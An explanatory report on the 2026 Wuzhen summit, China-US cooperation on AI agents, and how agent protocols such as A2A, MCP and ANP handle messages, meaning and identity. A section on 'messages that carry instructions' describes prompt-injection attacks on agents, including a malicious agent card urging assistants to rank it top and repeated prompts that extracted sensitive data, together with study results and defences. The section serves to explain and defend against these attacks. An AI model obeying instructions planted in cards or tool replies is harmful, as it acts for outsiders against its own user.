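# The 2026 Wuzhen Summit and cooperation between China and the United States on AI agents

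## The Wuzhen Summit and the call for cooperation on AI agents

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, holds an annual summit in Wuzhen, a canal town in the eastern Chinese province of Zhejiang. The summit covers the internet and, lately, mostly artificial intelligence. The 2026 summit ran from 2 to 5 November. On the sidelines of the opening ceremony on 3 November, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times interviewed Debora Comparin, who co-chairs a group on trust and identity for AI agents at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. She told the newspaper that China and the United States both lead in AI and that "we absolutely need constructive cooperation". According to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), she saw an opportunity to cooperate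 on the technical rules that let AI agents from different companies work together. In her view, Chinese and American firms could work with European partners on protocols and safeguards, so that businesses can deploy agents securely and the agents can interact across platforms.

She had come to the summit for the first time to learn about China's AI companies, especially those that build agents. *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) quotes her as calling China "very advanced" in the field, with capabilities from making chips to training models. A country that can do all of this domestically could also build agents that interact only with one another, which is roughly what common rules would prevent.

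An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions, often through other programs or agents. A chatbot asked about flights to Shanghai writes an answer, while an agent can compare fares, buy the ticket and add the trip to a calendar. To do this, the agent has to communicate with the airline's software, a bank's software and perhaps an agent run by the airline. A protocol is an agreed set of message formats and steps that two programs follow when they communicate. Rival email providers can exchange messages because they all follow the same protocols. Interoperability is the ability of systems from different makers to work together without a custom connection for each pair.

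The cost comes from the custom connections. If ten companies want their agents to deal with one another and each pair builds its own link, they need 45 links, and a hundred companies need 4,950. With a common protocol, each company does the work only once.

Connected agents can exchange messages but may still be unable to work together. Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, made this distinction in July 2026 while explaining a Chinese proposal on agents to the state broadcaster. In 央视's *未来全球智能体如何建设良好生态？* (2026), Hu says that connection depends on common network protocols, interoperability on interfaces that share the same meanings, and trust on a common identity mechanism. Without shared meanings, two agents could exchange a delivery date correctly but disagree about whether it is the day the goods leave or the day they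 arrive.

### The conference and its critics

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, started the summit with the Zhejiang government in 2014. Wuzhen had 12 internet-related enterprises just before the first summit and more than 1,200 by 2024, according to Tao and Chu (2026) in *Open source and practical AI take center stage at Wuzhen Summit*.

In July 2022 the conference became an international organisation. The World Internet Conference's page *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) lists six founders. Five are Chinese: the national computer emergency response centre, the China Internet Network Information Center, the companies Alibaba and Tencent, and the research institute Zhejiang Lab. The sixth is the GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile network operators. 求是网's *携手构建全球人工智能开源生态* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist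 Party's theoretical journal Qiushi, gives the membership as more than 240 institutions, companies and individuals from nearly 50 countries and regions. The conference can gather people and publish documents, but unlike the ITU, which governments founded by treaty, it has no member states to bind.

The summit's standing motto is "jointly building a community with a shared future in cyberspace". The idea, which President Xi Jinping set out in Wuzhen in 2015, is that all countries depend on one network and should govern it together. But the first principle Xi named was respect for "cyber sovereignty", meaning each government's right to regulate the internet on its own territory, and foreign critics have mostly focused on that principle. Amnesty International warned the same year that the Chinese authorities wanted to rewrite the rules of the internet so that censorship and surveillance would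 become normal everywhere. The organisers had also caused friction at the first summit by slipping a draft declaration with a passage on sovereignty under guests' hotel doors late at night, shortly before the close. They then dropped the declaration. In December 2015 Lu Wei, who then ran the CAC, said that "censorship" was the wrong word and that China managed the internet, which it had learned to do from Western countries.

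The old dispute has practical consequences for agents. A technical rule that shows who is responsible for an agent helps a customer who wants to know whom to sue, but it also helps a government that wants to know who is behind every agent on its network. The customer and the government may want quite different things from the same rule.

### Open source and the "digital iron curtain"

About 1,800 guests from 138 countries and regions came to the 2026 summit, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). Premier Li Qiang gave the keynote speech. Yolanda Díaz, a deputy prime minister of Spain, and Li Junhua, a UN under-secretary-general, also spoke at the opening. The organisers arranged 27 sub-forums alongside the main forum, more than at any earlier summit, and a meeting attended by ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries.

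The theme was "Open Source and Openness, Joint Contribution and Shared Benefits". In AI, open source usually means publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and adapt the model. Chinese companies specialise in this. According to *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展* (2026), a report in the state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), these companies' open models have passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, and Alibaba's Qwen family alone has over 470 models and four billion downloads. At the summit, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, argued that only open source can make AI widespread.

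The slogan has a real economic basis. As the Qiushi commentary argues, small technology firms in poorer countries can afford neither to train a large model from scratch nor to keep paying for the leading closed ones. Xinhua gives the example of Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google scientist in Uganda, who built a system called Sunflower on Qwen to give farmers weather and farming advice in local languages. He chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customise.

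Some Chinese commentators used the theme to draw a contrast with the United States. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing industry institute, told Tao and Chu that American companies lean towards closed source and operate in separate "silos". This conflates the openness of models with the ability of agents to work together. A company can download Qwen, build an agent on it, and find that the agent cannot exchange tasks with a supplier's agent because the two follow different protocols. And an agent built on a closed American model can work with one built on an open Chinese model if both follow the same protocol. Open weights determine who may run a model, while Comparin's proposal concerns the protocols that finished agents use with each other, so a summit devoted to open weights does not automatically advance it.

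In his keynote Li Qiang promised that China would respect other countries' legitimate cybersecurity concerns and work with them on security, and that it would oppose the creation of a "digital iron curtain". Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, repeated the line at a press conference the same day. The reported passages name no country, but the image has a history. SCMP's *World does not want AI iron curtain, China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* describes an earlier commentary in the party's press whose author aimed it at American investment restrictions, chip export controls and limits on cloud computing. The same author called on the two countries to develop and govern AI together. The Qiushi commentary on the summit is harsher. Its author accuses unnamed countries of trying to monopolise advanced chips, data and computing power, and unnamed companies of writing sweeping regional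 restrictions into their user agreements to keep competitors out. (Foreigners who have tried to open a blocked website from a hotel in China might have their own use for the phrase "digital iron curtain".)

So "cooperation" already had a political meaning when Comparin spoke. For the Chinese government, it includes an end to American restrictions. Comparin's proposal is much narrower, and companies could start on it while the restrictions stay in place.

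### The 18 proposals

On 4 November the organisers published the Action Initiative for Jointly Building Global Open Artificial Intelligence. Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) lists the four headings that group its 18 proposals: openness and development, security and trustworthiness, taking part in dialogue and governance, and sharing the benefits so that nobody is left out.

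The argument is that computing power, data and talent matter more and more, but a small number of countries and companies hold most of them, so few can develop and apply large foundation models. This may create a new digital divide. According to the state broadcaster's summary, reprinted in 金融界's *乌镇峰会发布开放AI行动倡议 推动算力数据共建共享* (2026), countries should respond by building and sharing pools of computing power and high-quality datasets, setting up a seed fund for open-source projects, and helping countries of the Global South develop local versions on an open base.

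These are large requests, and the summary gives no sums, deadlines or responsible bodies. Someone would have to buy the chips for a shared computing pool, decide who gets time on them and pay for the electricity. A pool that mixes Chinese and American hardware would also have to satisfy American controls on chip exports. The summary does not mention agent protocols, although they would fit under its heading on security and trustworthiness. They were covered that day in a separate sub-forum on interconnected and interoperable agents.

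唐 (2026) reports in *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会闭幕 达成多项成果共识* that Ren Xianliang, the organisation's secretary-general, presented the initiative to the press on the summit's last day. The summit also produced a report on the safety and governance of frontier AI and a guide to e-commerce for economies of the Global South.

### Agents and robots at the expo

The Light of the Internet Expo, the summit's trade fair, had 671 exhibitors, including Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft, from 54 countries and regions. The exhibitors brought over 1,000 new products and technologies. Visitors could watch more than 100 robots at work.

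At Tencent's stand, people queued to try WorkBuddy, an agent for office work. A visitor typed in a task, and the agent called up tools and returned slides, a spreadsheet formula, a mind map, or an edited or translated document. It also helps write computer code and checks the code's quality as it goes, according to *智能互联 智见未来*, a People's Daily report from the fair (刘, 2026). Tencent says the product has over 50,000 partners and developers.

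DBAPP Security, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, showed agents it calls digital employees, which plan and carry out the work of security specialists. They do penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems to find vulnerabilities before someone else does. They also audit code and run security operations around the clock.

Sir Run Run Shaw Hospital in Hangzhou presented a system of agents for liver disease that covers screening, diagnosis, staging, treatment and follow-up. It imitates a consultation among doctors from several specialties. Some local hospitals in Zhejiang already use it, according to the Guangming Daily report *智涌乌镇，触摸未来* (张, 2026). Ding Yong, who heads the outpatient department, said that moving from a good laboratory score to stable clinical use still requires trials at several centres, admission to clinical practice, and ethical compliance.

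One robot, a two-legged humanoid, played badminton against visitors without remote control or a pre-written routine. It predicted the path of the shuttlecock, moved to the spot and hit it back. A row of mechanical arms gave massages. Their makers had used motion-capture equipment to record the force, angle and path of professional masseurs' movements, then trained the arms to imitate them. Customers could adjust the pressure by voice.

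The agents on this list serve the person or organisation using them. None is described as taking on a job from another company's agent, let alone a foreign one. Sugon Cloud's OneBox, one of the launches, is a desktop agent for government offices and businesses. It runs inside the customer's own systems, with controls on what it can access, and its selling point is that internal documents stay inside. A buyer with those priorities will want strong safeguards before letting the agent deal with outsiders.

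Of the two halves of Comparin's proposal, safeguards had more support in Wuzhen. Ye Jian, president of the security firm 360, said that a model's mistake used to mean saying the wrong thing, but an agent's mistake can mean doing the wrong thing. Ye was there partly to sell 360's 紧箍宙 system, which limits an agent's permissions, keeps its actions open to audit and lets a person halt a dangerous operation. Yun Xiaochun, chief scientist of Zhongguancun Laboratory, who had no such product to sell, was more worried. Yun warned that once AI moves into machines, the harm can be physical and irreversible, and said developers should combine identity checks, a smaller attack surface and limits on behaviour. Agents from different makers would need to handle identity checks and limits on behaviour in a common way to work together.

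### The evidence for the call

Comparin's remarks about China and the United States reached the public through Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily. They appear in two articles, one from 3 November and one that People's Daily Online ran on 6 November. The reporter Tao Mingyang worked on both, and the key quotation is identical except for one small difference in wording, so the articles almost certainly draw on a single interview and do not independently confirm each other.

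The two articles also describe the cooperation differently. In the 3 November article, it concerns "open source and standardization". Only the 6 November article mentions technical rules for agents and European partners, and it does so in Tao's paraphrase, so we can't tell whether Comparin raised the European partners unprompted or agreed to a suggestion in a question. The paraphrase also doesn't name a protocol, a company or a first step.

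None of this is a reason to doubt that she called for cooperation. A co-chair of an international group on agent identity could hardly do the job without talking to engineers from both countries, and it would be much stranger if she had told a Chinese newspaper that the two should work separately. But the Global Times report is not enough to show that there was a wider movement at Wuzhen for Chinese-American work on agents. The newspaper had an obvious reason to quote a foreign expert calling for cooperation, days after the US government had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

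The other people cited in the 6 November article add little on this point. Chen Jing, of a research institute in Beijing, talked about the costs of export controls and investment scrutiny. Liu Dingding, a technology analyst, talked about how foreign companies can commercialise their technology while Chinese manufacturers upgrade. Tao does not indicate that either was in Wuzhen. The article also repeats another outlet's report of a remark the chairman of Qualcomm China made at an industry conference in October.

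Press reports on the summit's sub-forums mention sessions on cyberspace cooperation under China's Global Governance Initiative, digital policy, robotics, spatio-temporal intelligence, low-carbon technology and agent interoperability, but none on China and the United States. Neither Xinhua's report of the opening nor Science and Technology Daily's account of the outcomes mentions Comparin, and Xinhua lists no American official among the speakers.

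Others did ask for common standards. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, said he hoped the Wuzhen Summit would do more to coordinate standards, which he called the core support for interoperability, in AI especially. Hu Naying suggested that bodies such as the ITU produce technical specifications and meetings such as Wuzhen bring the parties to agreement. Both statements appear in *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (龚, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a report in the Chinese edition of Science and Technology Daily. They fit Comparin's view well, but Taddei works in the same UN agency as she does, so his support is not fully independent. Neither he nor Hu singled out China and the United States.

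On the day the expo opened, a direct call for Chinese-American cooperation came from outside the summit, in another Chinese outlet, Yicai Global. *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), an opinion piece by Zhang Yue, lists technical standards, along with AI safety, crisis communication and scientific research, as fields where the rivalry makes joint work more important.

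Support from American participants would be stronger evidence, since cooperation needs them and they had less reason than their hosts to praise it. Several US companies had stands or collected awards, but this is evidence of interest in Chinese customers, not of a wish to write protocols together. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at Stanford University who appears in the report by 龚 and colleagues as 汪丛青, praised the summit's emphasis on openness at a time when many regions are closing themselves off. He also recommended China's step-by-step revision of its AI rules as a reference for others. Neither remark was a proposal for joint standards. The closest American parallel came a year earlier, at the 2025 summit, from Christopher Millward, who heads the United States Information Technology Office, a body that represents American technology companies in China. *Washington and Beijing share principles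 on AI governance* (Dang, 2025) reports that he saw "a lot of alignment" between the two countries on AI governance. Millward was speaking at a forum on frontier models, and about principles of governance rather than the messages that agents send each other.

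## How agents from different developers exchange requests

Comparin's reported remarks did not single out a protocol. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) compares 18, but three are enough to understand the design choices. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent find another and give it a task. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), started by Chinese developers, is an open-source protocol for communication between agents.

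Suppose a traveller in Chicago asks an American company's assistant to book a hotel room in Hangzhou for two nights, at no more than 900 yuan a night. A Chinese company runs the hotel's booking agent, and neither company has heard of the other. This example is invented, but protocol designers use a very similar one. *Project Progress*, a set of slides from the World Wide Web Consortium's AI Agent Protocol Community Group, lists hotel booking as a use case, with a "personal agent" that acts for the user and a "service agent" that works for other agents.

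### A hotel booking through A2A

Google published A2A in April 2025 and in June donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. IBM merged a rival protocol into A2A in August. The developers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, and Microsoft (2026) describes it as the first stable version ready for production.

The assistant begins by fetching the hotel agent's card, a public file with the agent's name, abilities and address. A2A puts this file at the same path on every domain, /.well-known/agent-card.json, so an assistant that knows the hotel's domain knows where to look. A simplified card might be:

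```json
{
  "name": "Lakeside Hotel booking agent",
  "description": "Checks rooms and takes bookings",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0",
     "url": "(the agent's address)"}
  ],
  "skills": [
    {"id": "book_room", "description": "Books a room by date and price"}
  ]
}
```

The card is written in JSON, plain text that pairs field names with values. The "supportedInterfaces" field lists the technical ways to reach the hotel's agent in order of preference, and the assistant takes the first one it can use. The "skills" field describes what the agent can do. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) compares the examples in this field to product copy, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work.

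The assistant then sends its request:

```json
{
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {"message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "One room, two nights, at most 900 yuan a night"},
      {"data": {"checkIn": "2027-03-12", "checkOut": "2027-03-14",
                "maxPricePerNight": 900, "currency": "CNY"}}
    ]
  }}
}
```

The hotel's agent could answer a quick question with a single message. A booking takes longer, so it opens a task with an identifier that both sides use from then on:

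```json
{"task": {"id": "task-31", "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING"}}}
```

The assistant can check on the task at intervals, keep a connection open to receive updates as they happen, or give the hotel's agent an address to send them to. By default, though, the assistant's first call does not return until the task finishes or pauses. Ghumare calls this sensible for a five-second answer and bad for a twenty-minute job.

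Perhaps the hotel has two rates under the limit. Its agent moves the task to a state called INPUT_REQUIRED and attaches a question: 820 yuan with no refund, or 890 yuan with free cancellation? The assistant asks the traveller and replies with the same task identifier. (A related state, AUTH_REQUIRED, pauses the task until a credential or a person's approval arrives.) The traveller picks the flexible rate, and the hotel's agent returns the result, which A2A calls an artifact:

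```json
{"artifact": {"name": "booking", "parts": [{"data": {
  "confirmation": "HZ-2048", "pricePerNight": 890, "currency": "CNY",
  "freeCancellationUntil": "18:00 on 11 March"}}]}}
```

A final update sets the task to COMPLETED. The task could also have ended as failed, cancelled or rejected, for instance if the hotel had no rooms. A2A has separate, named errors for messages that break its rules. An assistant built for the older version 0.3 gets VersionNotSupportedError from a hotel agent that accepts only 1.0, and trying to cancel a finished task produces TaskNotCancelableError. If the traveller changes plans a week later, the assistant therefore has to open a new task to give up the room.

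A2A treats the agent on the other end as opaque, so the hotel's agent never shows its model, tools or internal plan. This should suit companies that want a foreign firm's business but do not want to show it how their agent works.

A2A has no standard registry, so the assistant must get the hotel's domain from a catalogue, a search or the traveller. A card describes an agent's skills only through names, tags, descriptions and examples, so, as Ghumare points out, a model must still judge which agent suits a request, or the developer must supply a list. Payments use a separate protocol alongside A2A.

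More than 150 organisations support A2A, but its public use seems small so far. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a search of 36.1 million internet domains that found 310 valid agent cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The count misses agents inside company networks, and probably also cards written only for version 0.3, which had a single address instead of the list of interfaces that version 1.0 requires. Still, an assistant looking for a Hangzhou hotel's agent card would most likely find none and have to use the hotel's website.

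### MCP and the hotel's reservation system

The hotel's agent has to find out whether a room is free, and MCP is made for that step. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems, as Granados (2026) recounts. An MCP client, which is part of the agent's software, sends requests to an MCP server, a small program in front of whatever the agent needs to use. The Model Context Protocol documentation divides what a server can provide into tools for actions, resources for data and prompts as templates. The hotel's agent might send its reservation system this:

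```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_rooms",
  "arguments": {"checkIn": "2027-03-12", "nights": 2, "maxPrice": 900}}}
```

The layout follows JSON-RPC, an older convention for calling a function on another computer by sending its name and inputs. A2A can also use JSON-RPC.

Earlier versions of MCP opened each connection with a handshake, after which the server could keep a session for the client. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, drops both. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it without a record of earlier requests. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, developers had pressed for this change because it makes large services easier to run. A client can optionally call "server/discover" first to learn what a server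 can do. If the reservation system needs input during a call, such as confirmation of a price, it returns "input_required" and the client repeats the call with the answer. Long jobs use an extension called Tasks, in which the client checks back for the result.

The main MCP software kits get nearly half a billion downloads a month, compared with 310 public agent cards. Downloads overstate use because automated builds can fetch the same kit repeatedly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Developers have been much faster to connect agents to tools than to strangers' agents.

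Ghumare writes that MCP covers how an agent uses a tool and A2A covers how it delegates work. MCP was not designed for handing a whole job to another company's agent. The hotel's agent would use A2A to communicate with the agent in Chicago and MCP to access its own reservation system.

### ANP and negotiated formats

Gaowei Chang started ANP as an open-source project in 2024, according to Chang's slides in *AWiki*. Its design is the most ambitious of the three. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) predicts that agents will replace most apps and proposes letting any agent deal with any other without a platform in between.

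ANP has three layers, and the bottom one handles identity and encryption. Each agent has a decentralised identifier (DID). The holder uses a cryptographic key to prove control of it, without a central register. The assistant would put its identifier and a signature in its first request, and the hotel's server would check the signature against a public key. The white paper compares the arrangement to email, where each provider manages its own accounts.

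In the middle layer, the agents can negotiate how they will communicate. The assistant describes what it needs in ordinary language and proposes a data format. The hotel's agent accepts, refuses or makes a counter-proposal. Once they agree, each side uses AI to write code for the format, and they test the code together on sample data before exchanging real messages. This is far too much work for a single two-night booking, and Chang and colleagues concede that negotiating every exchange afresh would be slow and expensive. It makes more sense for a travel agency that expects to send the hotel a thousand bookings. Even then, the joint test is important because both companies would be running code that an AI wrote after negotiating with an unfamiliar company's agent.

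The top layer covers descriptions of agents and ways to find them. The descriptions use JSON-LD, according to VIPS's *Agent Network Protocol (ANP)*. JSON-LD is a form of JSON that can link a field name to a published definition. Chang's slides extend the hotel case along the supply chain, with agents at each step. The hotel buys toiletries from a supplier, which buys raw materials from another company.

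Much of this is still a plan. The W3C group, which Chang co-chairs, is working on a closely related design that uses the same identifier method. The group's slides list authentication, authorisation, agent descriptions and discovery among the parts it has yet to complete.

| | MCP | A2A | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started by | Anthropic, 2024 | Google, 2025 | Gaowei Chang and other open-source developers, 2024 |
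| Connects | An agent with tools and data | An agent with another agent that takes on a task | Any two agents on the open web |
| Current form | Version of 28 July 2026 | Version 1.0, March 2026 | White paper of 2025, with related work at W3C |
| Message format | JSON-RPC | JSON-RPC, gRPC (a compact binary format) or JSON over ordinary web requests | JSON-LD descriptions, with message formats open to negotiation |
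| Discovery | The client has the server's address and can query its abilities | A card at a fixed path on each domain | Published descriptions, which search agents can list |
| Leaves out | Delegating a job to an independent agent | A registry, fixed meanings for skills, payment | Completed rules for authorisation, description and discovery |

### What a shared protocol saves

Connecting every pair of n agents separately takes n(n−1)/2 links, so 20 agents need 190. If they share one standard, each agent implements it once, for a total of 20 implementations. Adding a twenty-first agent then takes one more implementation instead of 20 more links.

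These sums hold only if every developer picks the same standard. If ten of the agents use only A2A and the other ten only ANP, the 45 pairs within each group can communicate, but the 100 pairs between the groups cannot. If the first ten were American and the second ten Chinese, developers in both countries would save work, but every cross-border pair would still need its own link. The developers could close the gap by implementing both protocols in every agent, which would require 40 implementations instead of 20, or someone could run a gateway that translates between the protocols. Either option is far less work than building 100 separate links, so two competing standards would be more a nuisance than a disaster, provided both are open.

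An implementation also needs updating as the protocol changes. Version 1.0 of A2A changed field names and message layouts, and software written for version 0.3 cannot read the new messages without a compatibility mode. The official JavaScript development kit for version 1.0 came out four months after the specification froze. A careful hotel would support both versions for a while, which A2A allows.

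### Valid messages with different meanings

The assistant asked for at most 900 yuan a night, and the hotel's agent confirmed 890. If the hotel quotes prices before a 10 per cent service charge, the traveller pays 979 yuan a night, even though every message was valid and both agents fully followed A2A.

The deadline in the confirmation can also be misread. Free cancellation ends at 18:00 on 11 March, presumably in the hotel's local time. That is early morning in Chicago, so a traveller there who cancels at lunchtime that day is hours too late. The currency is also ambiguous if a developer replaces the example's code, CNY, with "¥", which can mean either yuan or yen.

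Yuan and colleagues found this weakness in most of the 18 protocols they surveyed, which handle the delivery and layout of messages well but do little to ensure that both sides mean the same thing. They give the example of an instruction to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask whether the customer means Illinois or Massachusetts, but a protocol can deliver the instruction correctly and still leave the receiving agent to guess. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) describes the same problem with a request for a flight to "New York".

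A2A's INPUT_REQUIRED state lets an agent stop and ask for clarification, and the current MCP can carry a question in the middle of a call. Yuan and colleagues therefore overstate the problem slightly when they write that agents lack built-in means of clarification. But no protocol can make an agent detect that it should ask. Neither the hotel's agent nor the assistant would ask what "price" means, because neither treats the word as ambiguous.

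Researchers tried to define terms in advance long before language models. Protocols of the 1990s and early 2000s such as KQML and FIPA-ACL came with formal vocabularies, and a FIPA-ACL message could specify which vocabulary it used. Developers found this approach too rigid and laborious for the open web, and specifying a vocabulary did not help two agents that had none in common. ANP's linked definitions could have the same problem if a Chinese hotel and an American travel company link "price" to different definitions.

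Language models reduce the old problem because they can read a note that no one foresaw, such as "plus 10% service charge", but they can also misread it and still produce a fluent answer. The practical remedy is probably to use a short list of strictly defined fields for terms that affect the cost, such as the total price with all charges and the cancellation deadline with its time zone, and ordinary language for the rest. Hotels and travel companies could agree on such a list without waiting for a general standard, though insurers and freight companies would then have to do the same tedious work for their own trades.

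### Messages that carry instructions

A prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. The assistant's language model receives the traveller's request, the hotel's card and the hotel's replies all as text, so it may treat a sentence from the hotel as if the traveller had written it. With A2A, this can happen before the assistant has asked the hotel for anything, because the assistant reads the card first.

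*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition, the largest quantitative study cited here. Participants tried to plant text where an agent would read it during a normal job, such as in an email, a file or a tool's reply. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent take a specific harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3 per cent. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models tested included Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, so both countries share this weakness.

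Even a 0.5 per cent success rate is a risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent, 200 attempts would give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. In the competition, successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate as attempts went on. But participants could see the conversation before they wrote their attack, and a dishonest hotel would usually know much less. The attacks had only one turn, whereas a booking through A2A can go back and forth, giving an attacker the chance to adapt. The rates are for models from 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, the organisers repeated the competition several times up to August 2026.

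*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment on A2A itself, in which researchers tried to get a system of cooperating agents to reveal sensitive information. One prompt failed in all five trials when sent once, but worked in three of five when repeated up to 15 times. Five trials prove very little, but the result fits the point about persistence.

In a study by Guirao and colleagues, two people read all 310 cards and judged 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency analysis service and included the claim that its agent "should be the top recommendation". A human customer would dismiss this as advertising, but an assistant choosing between services might treat it as an instruction.

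The researchers then tested whether nine language models could work as inspectors that read a card before the assistant does. They made 600 manipulated versions of 60 harmless real cards. The best inspector, GPT-5.5, caught 97 per cent of the manipulated versions and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals, while the weakest caught only a third. The real cards were harder to judge. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 bad ones but also flagged 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false. Some of the other models flagged nearly half of the harmless cards, and a hotel whose card was wrongly flagged could lose business. The study measured only whether inspectors recognise a bad card, not how often such a card would fool an assistant in use.

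A2A allows the card to carry a digital signature, which lets the assistant check who published the card and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature does not show that the card is accurate, because a dishonest hotel can also sign its card correctly.

Defences on the tool side have produced stronger results. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examines attacks in which hostile input passes through an agent to a sensitive operation in an MCP server. Without a defence, 56.61 per cent of trials succeeded. When the researchers added a warning about the specific weakness to each tool's description and had the agent review its call, the rate fell to 0.04 per cent. Most of the drop came from the review, which cut the rate to 2.19 per cent without any warning. Such results may not last. Dziemian and colleagues point to attacks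 that adapted to their target and got past defences for which the reported attack success rate had been zero.

A filter for hidden instructions would not catch an ordinary lie. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) reports experiments in which models refused explicit requests to deceive another agent but passed on false statements that their own user had presented as fact. The agents receiving those statements could be gullible. For example, a hotel manager could enter "last room at this price" in the reservation system every day, even when it was false. The hotel's agent would repeat the claim as fact, and the traveller's assistant might hurry the traveller into booking. A spending limit outside the model's control would still cap the traveller's losses if a message fooled the assistant.

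## How an agent proves its identity and its authority

Before the hotel's agent in Hangzhou holds a room for an assistant it has never dealt with, it needs to know which agent it is dealing with, who is responsible if the booking goes wrong, what the assistant may do and up to what price, and whether the assistant is likely to behave well. Engineers have good methods for establishing identity and ownership. Their methods for establishing authority work well between two parties but less well when authority is passed along a chain. They have very few methods for predicting behaviour.

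Proving an agent's identity doesn't prove its authority, and neither ensures that it follows instructions correctly. A genuine assistant from a well-known company may have no permission to spend its user's money, and one with full permission may still book the wrong week. There is no agreed way to verify an agent's identity, controller and authority before it deals with another organisation, according to W3C's *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group*, the page of a group that wants to write one. The ITU is also working on identity standards for agents, according to its *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*.

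### Signatures and certificates

Almost every method starts with a public-key signature. The hotel's agent keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

In a small example of RSA, a common signature system, the signer multiplies the primes 3 and 11 to get 33, and publishes 33 together with the number 3. The private key is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Software condenses the message to a number, say 2. The signer computes 2⁷ = 128, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 29, with the message. The receiver computes 29³ = 24,389, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the number condensed from the message. If someone alters the message, it will almost certainly condense to a different number and fail the check.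 Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key, but a typical real key uses a number of about 617 digits, and no one has publicly factored one that large.

Software in both countries has to support the same signature systems, which should be the easy part. China has its own national standard, SM2, but Alibaba Cloud's registration service for agents accepts RSA keys and a widely used type of elliptic-curve key.

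A signature shows only that the sender holds a particular key. An impostor can create a key pair in a second and call itself "Lakeside Hotel booking agent". To guard against this, a trusted authority can issue a digital certificate, a signed file, usually in the X.509 format, that ties a public key to a name. The assistant then needs a reason to trust the authority. Virus Bulletin's *Google 'suspends' CNNIC from Chrome's certificate store* (2015) explains how web browsers establish that trust. Another authority has signed the first one's certificate, and the chain continues up to a root authority whose public key came with the browser or the operating system.

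To check the hotel's agent, the assistant verifies each signature up to the root, checks the dates and the name, and confirms that no authority in the chain has withdrawn a certificate it issued. It also sends a new random number for the hotel's agent to sign. Otherwise an impostor could pass the check with a copy of the certificate, which is public.

An ordinary web certificate identifies a domain and contains nothing about agents. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an extra field for an agent's owner, trust level, capabilities and limits on delegation. It is an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The field would suit lasting facts such as the owner better than a traveller's budget, because certificates typically last for weeks or months and the budget may apply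 for only half an hour.

### Whose authorities count

Chinese and American companies can use the same kind of certificate and still reject each other's, because each company decides which root authorities to accept. They have already had this dispute over the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), one of the founders of the World Internet Conference.

In 2015 all the major browsers and operating systems trusted CNNIC's root. CNNIC had given MCS Holdings an intermediate certificate, which let MCS issue certificates itself, on condition that it did so only for domains it had registered. MCS put the key in a device that intercepts encrypted traffic, and certificates for Google's domains appeared. Google's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (Langley, 2015) reported no sign of abuse, but said that CNNIC had delegated its authority to an organisation unfit to hold it. Twelve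 days after discovering the certificates, Google announced that its products would stop recognising CNNIC's roots, with a temporary exception for CNNIC's existing customers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, refused CNNIC certificates dated 1 April 2015 or later. Both invited CNNIC to reapply. CNNIC called Google's decision "unacceptable", according to the South China Morning Post's *Google drops support for Chinese internet security certificates after trust breach*. A year later Google (2016) withdrew trust in stages from another Chinese authority, WoSign, and its related company StartCom.

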